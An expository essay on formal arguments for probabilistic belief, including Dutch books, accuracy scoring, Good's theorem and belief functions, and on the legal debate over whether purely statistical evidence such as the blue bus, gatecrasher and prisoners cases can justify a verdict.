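Frank Ramsey, who measured degrees of belief by bets, suggested the oldest of these arguments in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. Its main premise is that someone who gives a claim a probability of 30% thinks £30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true, and would buy or sell the ticket at that price.

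Suppose one of three keyholders certainly stole from a stockroom, and the manager puts their chances of being the thief at 40%, 35% and 25%. None is more likely guilty than not, so she records each as "not proved" and gives each a 0, as in Lord Hoffmann's binary system. Now suppose there is a ticket for each keyholder that pays £100 if that person is the thief. If the zeros were her degrees of belief, she would think every ticket worthless and would give all three to a bookmaker for nothing. One ticket must win, so she would lose £100 whoever the thief is. Using her original probabilities, she would have charged £40, £35 and £25 for the tickets and broken even.

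A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955, that no set of ordinary bets guarantees a loss for someone whose prices obey the rules.

One objection is that the manager can refuse to bet. As Alan Hájek points out, she might also meet a careless bookmaker who took the other side of the bets and gave her a certain profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore concludes that the trouble with such prices cannot be that they will lead to losses. Ramsey and de Finetti instead saw the loss as a sign of inconsistency. The three tickets together are certain to pay £100, yet the manager values each one at nothing. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* makes the comparison with logic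 exact. It counts a person as incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved.

That version of the argument still applies to people who refuse to bet. But it assumes that each claim has one fair price for both buyer and seller, which people who reject sharp probabilities deny.

David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis. Leggatt's two hidden coins are enough to show how it works. A woman gives two heads a probability of 25%, and she thinks that a look at one coin is too weak a clue to change her mind. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two tickets:

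- for £25, a ticket that pays £100 if both coins show heads
- for £12.50, a ticket that pays £25 if the first coin shows tails

Both prices are fair by her own probabilities. Then somebody uncovers the first coin. If it shows tails, she collects £25. If it shows heads, she still gives two heads a probability of 25%, so she sells the first ticket back for £25. Either way, she has spent £37.50 and received £25. If she had updated to 50%, she would have asked £50 for the ticket after seeing heads, and her loss would not have been guaranteed.

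The bookmaker has to know the bettor's updating rule in advance, because he must choose the bets before the coin is uncovered. He can't exploit a person who has no rule, although she also has no method for updating. A deeper doubt is whether a price on Monday and a price on Tuesday can contradict each other as two prices on Monday can, since people are allowed to change their minds. Mahtani leaves open whether her account covers the updating version of the argument.

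### Plausibility as a number

Richard Cox's theorem, from 1946, doesn't involve bets. It is the result behind the argument by Lazic that consistent comparisons of plausibility behave like probabilities. He lists these conditions for any consistent system of grading plausibility:

- The grades respect logic, so that a claim and its denial cannot both be true.
- Evidence that favours one explanation raises its standing, and irrelevant evidence changes nothing.
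- The order of reasoning makes no difference, so a juror may consider motive before opportunity or after it.
- All the relevant evidence counts, within the limits of admissibility.
- People in equivalent states of knowledge assign equivalent grades.

The order condition does most of the mathematical work. The plausibility that the accused had both a motive and an opportunity depends on the plausibility of the motive, x, and the plausibility of the opportunity given the motive, y. Call the result F(x, y). To add a third claim with plausibility z, a juror can combine the first two and then the third, or combine the last two and then the first. The answers must agree:

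F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is smooth and increasing, it has to be ordinary multiplication, perhaps after a change of scale. Starting with A or with B must give the same result, so the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B. Bayes' rule is a rearrangement of that equation.

Lazic invites doubters to write a computer program that reasons by relative plausibility. This is a fair challenge to anyone who offers plausibility as a complete method, but it has less force against Allen and Pardo, who mainly want to describe what jurors do. A doubter should object to an earlier step, where Lazic represents each plausibility by a single real number. He thinks this is natural because plausibilities have to be ranked, but people cannot always rank them. For example, a person may have no answer when asked whether it is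 more plausible that the treasurer is a thief or that a ship sank because of worn plating. Without a complete ranking, we cannot represent each claim's plausibility by a single number.

### Penalties for inaccuracy

The accuracy argument, which the American philosopher James Joyce put forward in 1998, starts from the idea that a degree of belief is better the closer it is to the truth. The usual measure is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the degree of belief and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

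Someone who is 30% sure of a claim but records 0 has a 30% chance of a penalty of 1 and a 70% chance of no penalty, so she expects 0.30. If she records 0.3, she expects 0.3 × 0.49 plus 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. In general, for a probability p and a recorded figure x:

expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (p − x)²

The first term is the uncertainty that only more evidence can remove, and the second is the penalty for recording anything other than p. The table applies this to a person who adopts a civil court's 0 or 1 as her own belief.

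| Probability | Recorded as | Expected penalty | Penalty if she records the probability | Cost of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 49% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Rounding a probability to 0 or 1 adds little to the expected penalty near the ends of the scale and much more in the middle. At 30%, recording 0 earns an average penalty of 0.30, which is worse than recording 50%, where the penalty is 0.25 whatever the truth is. A court doesn't have to believe the 0 it records, so the penalty applies only if the court uses that 0 in a later estimate, as the judges in the care cases did.

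The result reverses if the penalty is the distance from the truth rather than its square. Someone who is 30% sure would then expect a penalty of 0.30 for recording 0 and 0.42 for recording 0.3, so she would expect to do better by rounding. The argument therefore needs a reason to prefer measures on which people expect the probability they hold to do better than any other, which philosophers call strictly proper. Joyce's reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), is that any probability could be the only rational response to some body of evidence. It couldn't be the only rational response if a person who held it expected another figure to do as well. Readers who already think in degrees of belief will accept this, but a person who thinks that belief comes in only two grades has no reason to.

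If inaccuracy is measured by a strictly proper and continuous score, then for every set of degrees of belief that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that obeys them and is certain to score better. No set that obeys the rules can be beaten in this way. For example, suppose someone gives a claim 60% and its denial 60%. Her total Brier penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. At 50% each it would be 0.50, so she is certain to do better by switching.

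Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson objected with the case of a man who knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. He assigns 70% to heads and, carelessly, 60% to tails. Every pair of figures that is certain to have a lower penalty than his moves heads away from 70%, so he could say that his evidence rules out switching to any of them. But because he knows the chances, he should expect a penalty of 0.51 with 70% and 60%, and only 0.42 with 70% and 30%.

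Greaves and Wallace (2006) extended the approach to updating in *Justifying conditionalisation*. They compared plans that a person could make before the evidence arrives, and proved that a plan to follow Bayes' rule has the best expected accuracy. One example of such evidence is the treasurer's receipts, which an honest man can produce 90% of the time and a thief 20%.

| Plan | If receipts are missing | If receipts are in order | Expected penalty |
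|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Round to a verdict | 100% | 0% | 0.13 |
| Use Bayes' rule | 77% | 9% | 0.11 |

The expectation is calculated from the trustees' own starting probability, so the proof gives them a reason to make the plan. The proof doesn't show that they should stick to the plan once the receipts have arrived, but other philosophers have argued for that separately.

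The proof also assumes that they know beforehand what the possible observations are and that exactly one will occur. Miriam Schoenfield showed that when this assumption fails, the best plan is to update on the fact that they received the evidence. That is why the warehouse manager had to treat the investigator's report itself as his evidence.

### Free evidence

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Ramsey had reached the same result in a note he left unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses a neglected forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931.

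After seeing the evidence, the trustees can still do whatever they would have done without it. Their best choice for each possible result is therefore at least as good as that default, and so also at least as good on average. Asking for receipts cut their expected loss from 6 units to 2.6, a reduction much larger than the 0.7 they expected to lose by offending an honest man.

The gain is an average, and seven honest treasurers in the hundred charities still lost their posts. The theorem also depends on several conditions. The evidence must be free, and gathering it must take no time and offend no one. The trustees must expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Looking must not change the facts relevant to the decision. The trustees must also judge acts by their average results, because a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can sometimes do better by not looking.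 A court that excludes relevant evidence therefore needs a reason to think that one of these conditions fails, for example because the evidence would lengthen the trial or because jurors would be likely to misjudge it.

The former colleague's opinion of the treasurer had no value in Good's sense, because it could not change the trustees' decision. It would still make their belief more accurate on average, lowering the expected Brier penalty from 0.210 to 0.203. Wayne Myrvold proved that any observation that might change a person's probability raises its expected accuracy, so a person who cares about the truth for its own sake has a reason to listen to the colleague.

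### What consistency leaves out

A trustee who dislikes the treasurer could start with a 99.9% probability of theft and still meet every requirement so far. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from him, although one who knew the treasurer would expect to make a large one. He would also expect his own probability to be the most accurate, because he uses it to calculate expected accuracy. He could also misjudge likelihood ratios without violating any of these requirements.

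Some philosophers have tried to derive further rules from the accuracy approach. It supports matching a known chance, so someone who knows only that the chance of rain is 76% should be 76% sure of it. Richard Pettigrew showed that a person who cares only about avoiding the worst possible score should start by giving every possibility the same probability. But that is an extreme attitude to risk. Offered a choice between £2 for certain and a bet that wins £1,000,000 if there is an odd number of stars but only £1 otherwise, such a person would take the £2. Equal probabilities also depend on how one lists the possibilities, as Posner's 50% starting point did.

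The arguments also describe a reasoner with unlimited time. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, even a theorem that nobody has proved yet. A person who is 50% sure of a difficult mathematical statement is open to a Dutch book from anyone who knows the proof, even though 50% may be her most reasonable estimate. Ordinary evidence raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a juror with ten facts that might all be connected would need over a thousand probabilities for each side. Real jurors have to approximate, and a proof about perfect reasoners gives them little help in choosing between approximations.

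### Ranges and belief functions

The statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, dropped the assumption that each claim has a single fair price. In his theory the trustees might pay up to £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if the treasurer is a thief, sell one for no less than £40, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them as long as their prices match a set of ordinary probabilities, here everything from 20% to 40%. So the betting argument does not show that a degree of belief must be a single number.

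Bayes' rule then applies to every probability in the set. Missing receipts, with a likelihood ratio of 8, move the range to between 67% and 84%. The whole range is above the 50% threshold, so the trustees should suspend him. If the updated range were 40% to 60%, it would include the threshold, and the trustees would need a further rule, such as choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad.

Ranges of probabilities cause trouble for the other arguments. Schoenfield proved that, under a few natural conditions on how to score ranges, for any range there is a single probability that scores exactly as well whatever the truth is, so it is hard to see how evidence could ever require a range. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails under plausible decision rules for ranges.

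Suppose a woman is about to pay £45 for a ticket that pays £100 if a fair coin has landed heads. She has almost no idea whether a certain stranger is a thief, so her probability for that is a range from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows about both the coin and the stranger offers to tell her whether this is true: "The coin shows heads if and only if the stranger is a thief." If he says yes, her probability of heads becomes her probability that the stranger is a thief, so it widens from 50% to the same range. If he says no, it becomes her probability that the stranger is honest, which is also 10% to 90%. If she is a cautious bettor, she would refuse the ticket after either answer, so she has a reason to stop her friend from speaking.

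Cases like this are contrived, and they are a problem only if she judges a bet by the worst figure in her range. For most purposes, a range is an honest way to report a guess.

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer gave up more of probability theory. Their method, which Shafer set out in a 1976 book, lets a person leave some of her belief uncommitted. Suppose the rumour that a defendant spent the night in a bar has a 10% chance of coming from somebody who saw him there. The method gives 0.1 of support to "he was in the bar" and 0 to "he was elsewhere". The other 0.9 stays uncommitted, because a worthless rumour is not evidence for either claim. Weak evidence also accumulates under this method. A second independent rumour of the same quality raises the support to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, and ten such rumours together raise it to 0.65.

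This suits a juror who has no prior and doesn't want one. But if the defendant hardly ever went to bars, she has to add that as a separate item of evidence, which is easy to forget. She also cannot use her degrees of support as prices, because she would sell tickets on the two claims for £10 and nothing, then owe £100 on one of them. Shafer's followers can answer that support was never meant to be a price, but then they need a second method to turn support into something they can act on.

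### The lottery paradox

Many people who accept degrees of belief also want to say that they simply believe some things. On the threshold view, which some philosophers trace to John Locke, believing a claim means giving it a high enough probability. The threshold is calculated in the same way as a threshold for action. If a true belief is better than suspending judgment by R and a false one is worse by W, believing has the higher expected value when the probability is above W ÷ (R + W). If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 90%.

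Two people can therefore agree on the evidence for a claim and differ over whether to believe it. For example, both might think the claim is 65% likely to be true. One thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, so her threshold for belief is 67% and she suspends judgment. The other thinks a false belief is only 1.5 times as bad, so his threshold is 60% and he believes the claim.

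The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a problem for this view in 1961. Pawitan (2022) illustrates it in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* with a raffle that has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a person with a 90% threshold should believe of every ticket that it will lose. Yet she is certain that one will win. The probability that two given tickets both lose is 98%, that fifty all lose is 50%, and that all hundred lose is zero. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises for any threshold below 100% if the raffle is large enough.

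Kyburg responded by giving up the principle that someone who believes two things should believe both together. The scoring supports him. Believing of each of the hundred tickets that it will lose earns 99 points for the true beliefs and loses 9 for the false one, so the inconsistent set is well worth having. The same arithmetic applies to the patient who sued her surgeon, although her case had only two claims.

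Other philosophers think that plain belief is a separate attitude, which no probability captures. In their view, to believe something is to treat the question as settled and reason from the answer, and a person who reasons from a hundred answers at once needs them to be consistent. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a well-known set of rules for such beliefs. One rule, which they called preservation, is that a person who learns something consistent with her beliefs should keep all of them.

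Preservation works badly with weak evidence. Suppose the trustees believe that the treasurer is honest and would put the probability at 95% if asked. Ten independent facts then emerge, each 1.5 times as probable if he is a thief as if he is honest. Each fact is consistent with his honesty, so under Preservation the trustees keep their belief, although its probability has fallen to 25%. A defender can say that they should reopen the question when enough doubts have accumulated. But to know when that is, they need a running total of the doubts, and the obvious total is the one that Bayes' rule gives.

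The case for a separate attitude is stronger when the probabilities are high. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million, and has only the odds to go on, will usually say that she has almost certainly lost, but not that she knows or believes it. The next morning the newspaper prints a different number, and she throws the ticket away and tells her friends that she lost. If newspapers misprint one lottery number in ten thousand, the printed number is less likely to be correct than her ticket was to lose. A probability threshold for belief therefore cannot explain why she believes the printed number but did not believe that her ticket would lose. Courts draw a similar line when the only evidence against a defendant is statistical.

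## When a high probability seems not to be enough

The lottery player would not say that she knew she had lost, even at odds of a million to one. Many people are similarly reluctant to find against a defendant when the only evidence is statistics about a group he belongs to. Scholars usually discuss this reluctance through three invented cases, shown in the table as they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

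| Case | Facts | Probability against the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Gatecrasher (L. Jonathan Cohen, 1977) | A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets and no witnesses. The organisers sue one spectator. | 50.1% |
| Blue bus (Laurence Tribe, 1971) | A bus runs down a colour-blind woman. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the town's buses and Red Bus owns the rest. She sues Blue Bus. | 80% |
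| Prisoners (Charles Nesson, 1979) | In a yard of 100 prisoners, 99 kill a guard and one takes no part. Nobody can tell which one. Prosecutors charge a prisoner picked at random. | 99% |

Each probability is above the usual threshold for its standard of proof, which is 50% in a civil trial and about 90% in a criminal one. Yet most people think all three defendants should win. If they are right, legal proof requires more than a high enough probability.

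Refusing these verdicts also leads to errors. A court that let all 100 prisoners go would free 99 killers to protect one innocent man, whereas Blackstone was prepared to free only ten. In the rodeo case, the errors on each side are almost equal in number. Finding against every spectator would wrong the 499 who paid, while finding for every spectator would let 501 people avoid paying.

### A real bus and real DNA

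Tribe took his example from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts case that Guerra-Pujol describes in *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2014). At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus came towards her at speed. She swerved and hit a parked car. She did not see whose bus it was. Rapid Transit had the only licence to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable listed buses at 12:45 and 1:15, but another company ran buses elsewhere in the town.

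The trial judge ordered a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide, and the state's highest court upheld him in 1945. It accepted that the "mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim but said this was not enough, because a private or chartered bus could have been using the street. Guerra-Pujol objects that the same doubt would have remained even if Smith had identified the bus herself, since she could have misread or misremembered the name.

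Some American courts have been more willing to rely on DNA. In a "cold hit", the police find a suspect by searching a database of profiles, and often have little other evidence against him. They found John Puckett this way, as the only match among 338,000 profiles. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), the appeal judge wrote that a match could support a guilty verdict without other evidence if the chance that someone else left the material was one in a quintillion and the material's location, quantity and type ruled out casual contact.

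With a figure like that, a coincidental match among the world's eight billion people is very unlikely. The remaining doubt is mostly about laboratory mix-ups, which the figure doesn't cover. But the jury still receives a statistic about how rare a profile is, much as Smith's jury would have received one about who ran buses on Main Street. Any theory that explains why the bus company should win also has to account for DNA evidence.

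### Accepting the number and refusing the verdict

The psychologist Gary Wells tested these reactions in 1992. His participants read about Mrs Prob, who was walking her dog along a county road when a bus swerved and killed the dog. She was colour-blind and could not tell whether the bus was blue or grey. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reproduces versions of the story.

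Two groups judged whether the Blue Bus Company was liable for killing a dog. One group learned that the company ran 80% of the traffic on the road. The other learned that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his entries were right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus had killed the dog at about 80%, but only 8% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67% of the second.

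In two more versions, an official compared the tyre tracks with both companies' buses. When he reported that the tracks matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones, participants tended to find for the blue bus company. They tended to find against it when he said he believed a blue bus was responsible, based on a technique that was right 80% of the time.

Wells suggested that people count evidence against a defendant only if deciding that the defendant was not responsible would mean rejecting that evidence. If a grey bus killed the dog, the log entry was wrong, but the traffic figures were still right. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, found that a computer program's conclusion persuaded participants as well as a person's did, so the effect does not depend on trust in human witnesses. Their best-supported explanation was that people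 refuse to find a company liable when they can easily imagine that the other company's bus killed the dog, but this accounted for only part of the effect.

*Seeing is Believing* (Zamir, Ritov and Teichman, 2014) reports four experiments in which people remained reluctant to base liability on indirect evidence, even after the researchers allowed for its statistical form and for the lower probabilities people assign to it. They call this an "anti-inference bias". If they are right, statistics are only one kind of evidence that people trust less than a direct report.

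### Thin evidence and unstable evidence

One way to defend the popular verdicts is to deny that the probabilities are as high as they look. David Kaye, who showed that a 50% threshold produces the fewest errors, argued in 1979 that a plaintiff who offers only a statistic has a suspiciously thin case. Dale Nance, an American scholar of evidence law, similarly thinks a defendant should not lose when expected evidence is missing.

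In the blue bus case, it is sound Bayesian reasoning to count the lack of further evidence against the plaintiff. Suppose a woman hit by a blue bus has an 80% chance of finding more evidence against the company, such as a driver's log or a dented bumper, while a woman hit by a red bus will find none. If the plaintiff comes to court with only the market share, the lack of other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 100%, or 0.2. The odds that a blue bus hit her fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, a probability of 44%, so she loses under the ordinary standard.

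The argument doesn't work for the other two cases, because there is no more evidence to find. A court might penalise the rodeo's organisers for not printing tickets, but their carelessness has no bearing on whether a particular spectator paid, and in the prison yard nobody has neglected anything.

Other probabilists point to how easily new evidence could overturn the statistic. If a witness who is right 99% of the time said that the accused prisoner had stood aside, the probability of his guilt would fall from 99% to 50%. But it would fall just as far if the original 99% had come from an eyewitness and an equally reliable witness then contradicted her, so the size of the fall cannot be what distinguishes statistical evidence from eyewitness testimony.

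Günther's *Probability of Guilt* (2025) makes this idea more exact, using the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief. Günther thinks a court should convict only if it would be rational to believe that the defendant is guilty. Roughly, a belief is rational if its probability is high and would stay above 50% no matter what the believer learned, provided it was consistent with the belief. What the believer might learn depends on which possibilities she distinguishes.

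With the prisoners, a juror has to distinguish a hundred possibilities, one for each man who might be innocent. If she learned that the innocent man was either the defendant or Prisoner 2, the defendant could still be guilty, but the probability of his guilt would fall to exactly 50%. This makes her belief in his guilt unstable, so she should acquit. With an eyewitness who makes his guilt 99% likely, she has to distinguish only two possibilities, that the witness is right or that the witness is wrong. Only learning that the witness is wrong would undermine her belief, and that would contradict it, so she may convict.

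The theory gives the expected answer for the prisoners, but the answer depends on how the juror divides up the possibilities. In the blue bus case, if she distinguishes only the two companies, Blue Bus's 80% is stable and the company should lose. But if the town has eight blue buses and two red ones, and she treats each bus as a separate possibility, the belief that the bus was blue is unstable, because learning that the culprit was either one particular blue bus or one of the two red ones would lower its probability to a third. Similarly, the 50.1% at the rodeo is stable if she considers only whether this spectator paid, and unstable if she considers every combination of people who might have paid.

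The philosopher Julia Staffel had already made this objection. In an example that Günther adapts from her, exactly one of four people sneaked into a football match. Each sat in a different section, and based on the shares of gatecrashers in those sections, the probabilities that they did it are 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, respectively. Leitgeb's theory permits a juror to believe that the first person did it, although the evidence is purely statistical. If she also considers whether an unrelated coin landed heads, she has eight possibilities to distinguish, and the theory no longer permits the belief.

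Günther answers that a sensible juror ignores the coin, and that uneven statistics count as evidence about an individual because they favour one suspect over another. This position is consistent, but market shares of 80% and 20% are also uneven. His definition therefore explains why the prisoner should go free, but it also implies that Blue Bus should pay.

### Evidence that would look the same either way

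Edward Cheng, who wanted courts to compare the parties' stories, explains the problem differently. The organisers could present the same headcount against a spectator who had paid, so he gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. This means the headcount does nothing to prove their case, however high the probability it seems to support.

Christian Dahlman replied in 2020 that on plausible assumptions the likelihood ratio is well above 1. If 5% of rodeo spectators normally sneak in, learning that 501 of these 1,000 did so raises the probability for any one of them from 5% to 50.1%, which requires a ratio of about 19. If a prisoner normally has a 1% chance of joining in an attack, evidence that 99 out of 100 did so has a ratio of about 9,800.

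Cheng's argument fits the blue bus case better, because the company owns 80% of the buses whichever bus hit the woman. The market shares therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the starting probability unchanged. But a juror who knows the shares starts at 80%, and Cheng's view requires the court to ignore that starting point. Guerra-Pujol reads the Smith decision this way, as a rule that a prior alone can never meet the civil standard. The result under such a rule depends on the order in which a juror learns things. A juror who started at 50% and then heard the market shares would also reach 80%, but would count the shares as evidence with a ratio of 4.

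The philosopher Marcello Di Bello takes a middle position, arguing that the likelihood ratio for the prisoners and the rodeo is unknown because it changes with the background information. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) uses burglary as an example. If 74% of burglars have a previous conviction and only 1% of the public does, a previous conviction has a ratio of 74 for the claim that someone committed some burglary. But for the particular kind of burglary before the court, the share of culprits with a record could be anywhere from 40% to 95%.

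Even a 95% chance that the burglar has a record proves little about any one man who has one. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 would have a record, so each would have just under a 1% chance of being the burglar. Here the ordinary calculation is enough to clear the defendant, without a special theory of statistical evidence.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the missing element was a causal connection between the evidence and the fact to be proved. A blue bus passing in front of a witness causes her to say that the bus was blue, but the accident did not cause Blue Bus to own 80% of the town's buses. This explains the bus case well but the other cases less well. If the accused prisoner joined the attack, he is one of the reasons the video shows 99 attackers instead of 98. If the spectator sneaked in, he is one of the reasons for the gap between the headcount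 and the takings. Thomson can say that this is the wrong kind of connection, but she must then explain which kind is right. A court also never observes the connection itself and can only judge how likely it is that the witness spoke because she saw the bus.

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test called sensitivity. A person's belief is sensitive if they would not have held it if it were false. If a red bus had hit the woman, the market share would still have been 80%, so a belief based on that share is insensitive. If the accused prisoner had stood aside, the video would have shown 98 attackers, and a juror relying on the numbers would still have been 98% sure of his guilt.

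In Cohen's version of the rodeo case, the verdict is sensitive after all. If the spectator had paid, 500 people out of 1,000 would have paid, and the probability against him would have been exactly 50%, which is not enough for a civil verdict. Ross avoids this by using a version in which only 300 people paid. One more payment would then lower the probability only from 70% to 69.9%, which is still enough for a civil verdict.

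Sensitivity explains why a court might accept DNA while refusing market shares. If the defendant had not left the blood, his profile would almost certainly not have matched. But sensitivity doesn't explain why Wells's participants rejected the tyre tracks. The bus left those tracks, and a grey bus would probably have left different ones, so they should count as proper evidence on both Thomson's account and that of Enoch's group.

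Ross also objects that a jury can convict without doing anything wrong even when its belief in the defendant's guilt isn't sensitive. If he is innocent and every witness makes an honest mistake, the evidence may be overwhelming, but the jury's belief is false, and a false belief can't be sensitive. Supporters of the sensitivity requirement can answer that the method only has to be sensitive in general, but then they must say how reliable it has to be and what counts as the same method.

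### Whether the verdict changes what people do

Enoch and his co-authors think courts should care about sensitivity because insensitive evidence weakens the incentive to obey the law. They consider caring about sensitivity for its own sake a kind of fetish. Suppose a visitor to the rodeo knows that the organisers can win a lawsuit against anybody in the seats. Paying at the gate will not protect him, so he may as well sneak in. A prisoner who expects to be convicted whatever he does has one less reason to stand aside.

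However, refusing statistical evidence also undermines incentives. If the organisers can never win, paying is equally pointless, and a prisoner whom nobody can pick out of the crowd has nothing to fear from joining in. The real advantage of refusing is that it gives the organisers a reason to print tickets. The effects are easy to compare in the bus case. Suppose blue buses cause 80 accidents and red buses 20, and nobody can identify the bus in any of them.

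| Rule | Accidents Blue Bus pays for | Accidents Red Bus pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Market share is enough for a verdict | 100 | 0 |
| Market share is never enough | 0 | 0 |
| Each company pays in proportion to its share | 80 | 20 |

Under the first rule, the smaller company can drive carelessly without having to pay. Richard Posner, the judge who recommended even starting odds, made this objection in 1973 and added that the rule would penalise companies for being large. Under the second rule, neither company has to pay for accidents that nobody can trace. The third rule resembles the market-share liability that a California court adopted for drug makers. Under this rule, each company pays for the harm it causes if the two drive equally carefully.

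Ross doubts that cases like these are common enough to influence how anyone runs a bus company. The table suggests another weakness in the argument from incentives, which is a good reason not to make Blue Bus pay for everything but not a reason to leave the victims with nothing.

### Normality and knowledge

Martin Smith, a philosopher of knowledge, distinguishes what is improbable from what is abnormal. If an eyewitness swears that she watched a man commit a theft and he turns out to be innocent, there must be some explanation, such as poor light or a lie. If the accused prisoner turns out to be the one who stood aside, no special explanation is needed, because one prisoner did stand aside. The same is true if the accused spectator turns out to have paid, or if the bus turns out to have been red. Smith would allow a verdict against a defendant only when the defendant's innocence would need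 a special explanation given the evidence.

This gives the expected answer in all three cases, and it allows that a court can reasonably convict an innocent man when the evidence is misleading. But Ross points out that what needs explaining depends on how much people know. A psychologist who has studied hundreds of mistaken identifications may find another one no more surprising than a red bus. Chance matches of DNA profiles need no special explanation either, and Smith accepts that a cold hit should be treated like the other statistics. A court that followed him would have to acquit in a case such as *Abdelmalik* if the match were the only evidence.

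Ross also adds further statistics to the bus case. Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses on the route. Tyre marks at the scene fit 90% of its buses and 5% of the red ones, and a hubcap on the road fits 96% of its buses and 2% of the red ones. He doesn't do the sum, but it is short:

3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592

The odds that a Blue Bus vehicle was responsible are therefore about 2,600 to 1, a probability of 99.96%, if the tyres and hubcaps are independent. Few people would refuse a verdict against the company, though all of this evidence is statistical. Ross takes the example as a problem for every theory based on the quality of the court's belief. It is a serious problem for Smith, because a red bus with unusual tyres and an unusual hubcap could have caused the accident without anything abnormal happening. Thomson can accept the verdict, as can Enoch's group, because the bus itself left the marks and the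 hubcap.

Sarah Moss thinks the missing element is knowledge. On her view, a jury may convict only if it knows that the defendant is guilty, and it doesn't know this about the prisoner because it cannot rule out that he is the one who stood aside. In a civil case, the jury must be more than 50% confident, and that confidence must itself count as knowledge. The knowledge requirement explains the prisoner case, but the bus case is harder because a juror who has seen the market shares seems to know that Blue Bus is probably responsible. The rodeo case raises the same problem at 50.1%. Moss needs a reason to deny that these jurors know the defendant is probably liable, and her account of these cases depends largely on that reason.

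Günther's main objection is that nobody can know something false, so on Moss's account every conviction of an innocent person is illegitimate, even if all the evidence pointed to guilt. He adds that Moss does not explain how a jury gets from probabilistic evidence to knowledge.

### Is the reluctance a mistake?

A minority of philosophers and lawyers think that courts should accept the statistics and that the intuition against them is a bias. David Papineau and Larry Laudan hold versions of this view. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction as well as a civil ruling. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan suspect that the intuition comes from artificial examples and would weaken in realistic ones.

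Critics of the intuition that a high probability is not enough get their best evidence from comparing statistics with the testimony people prefer. Eyewitnesses in stressful situations make many mistakes, and few are right 99% of the time. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* suggests that the only difference may be that the risk of error is visible in a statistic and hidden in a witness's testimony. He doubts that visibility alone could matter much morally, although he admits that the intuition is hard to shake.

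Some people object that relying on statistics makes a wrongful verdict certain, since a court that convicted all 100 prisoners would be sure to punish an innocent man. But a court that convicted 100 defendants in separate trials, each on the word of a 99% reliable witness, would also convict one innocent person on average, and would have a 63% chance of convicting at least one. The difference between 63% and certainty seems too small to explain why one practice is normal and the other outrageous. Ross notes that the objection does not apply to a single bus accident.

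Experiments by Hal Arkes and colleagues in 2012 also count against the intuition. Adding a witness whom cross-examination had shown to be unreliable changed mock jurors' verdicts but not their probability estimates. Jurors who respond to worthless testimony are not tracking sensitivity, normality or knowledge. But the researchers also found that people who favoured the bus company strongly tended to agree that it is unfair to blame a company without proof of its direct involvement. These people may object on moral grounds unrelated to the probability.

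The usual moral objection is that relying on statistics fails to treat the defendant as an individual. Ross observes that a bus company has a weaker claim to such treatment than a prisoner, and the person on the other side is an injured pedestrian. He imagines a route where one company runs the only regular service and only one bus in 10,000 belongs to anyone else. A bus injures a pedestrian, who can no longer work, and no one sees whose bus it was. Ross is not reluctant to make the company pay. The example resembles Betty Smith's case, which she lost.

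British courts have faced the same problem with asbestos. Workers who had breathed it in at several negligent firms fell fatally ill, and none could show which firm's fibres were responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed such workers to recover damages without that proof, and later cases relied on statistics about exposure and risk. Ross thinks this was right, because firms with equally low standards are equally to blame, and which of them did the damage is a matter of luck. The same reasoning would apply to two careless bus companies, but not to a careful company whose only connection with the accident is its size.

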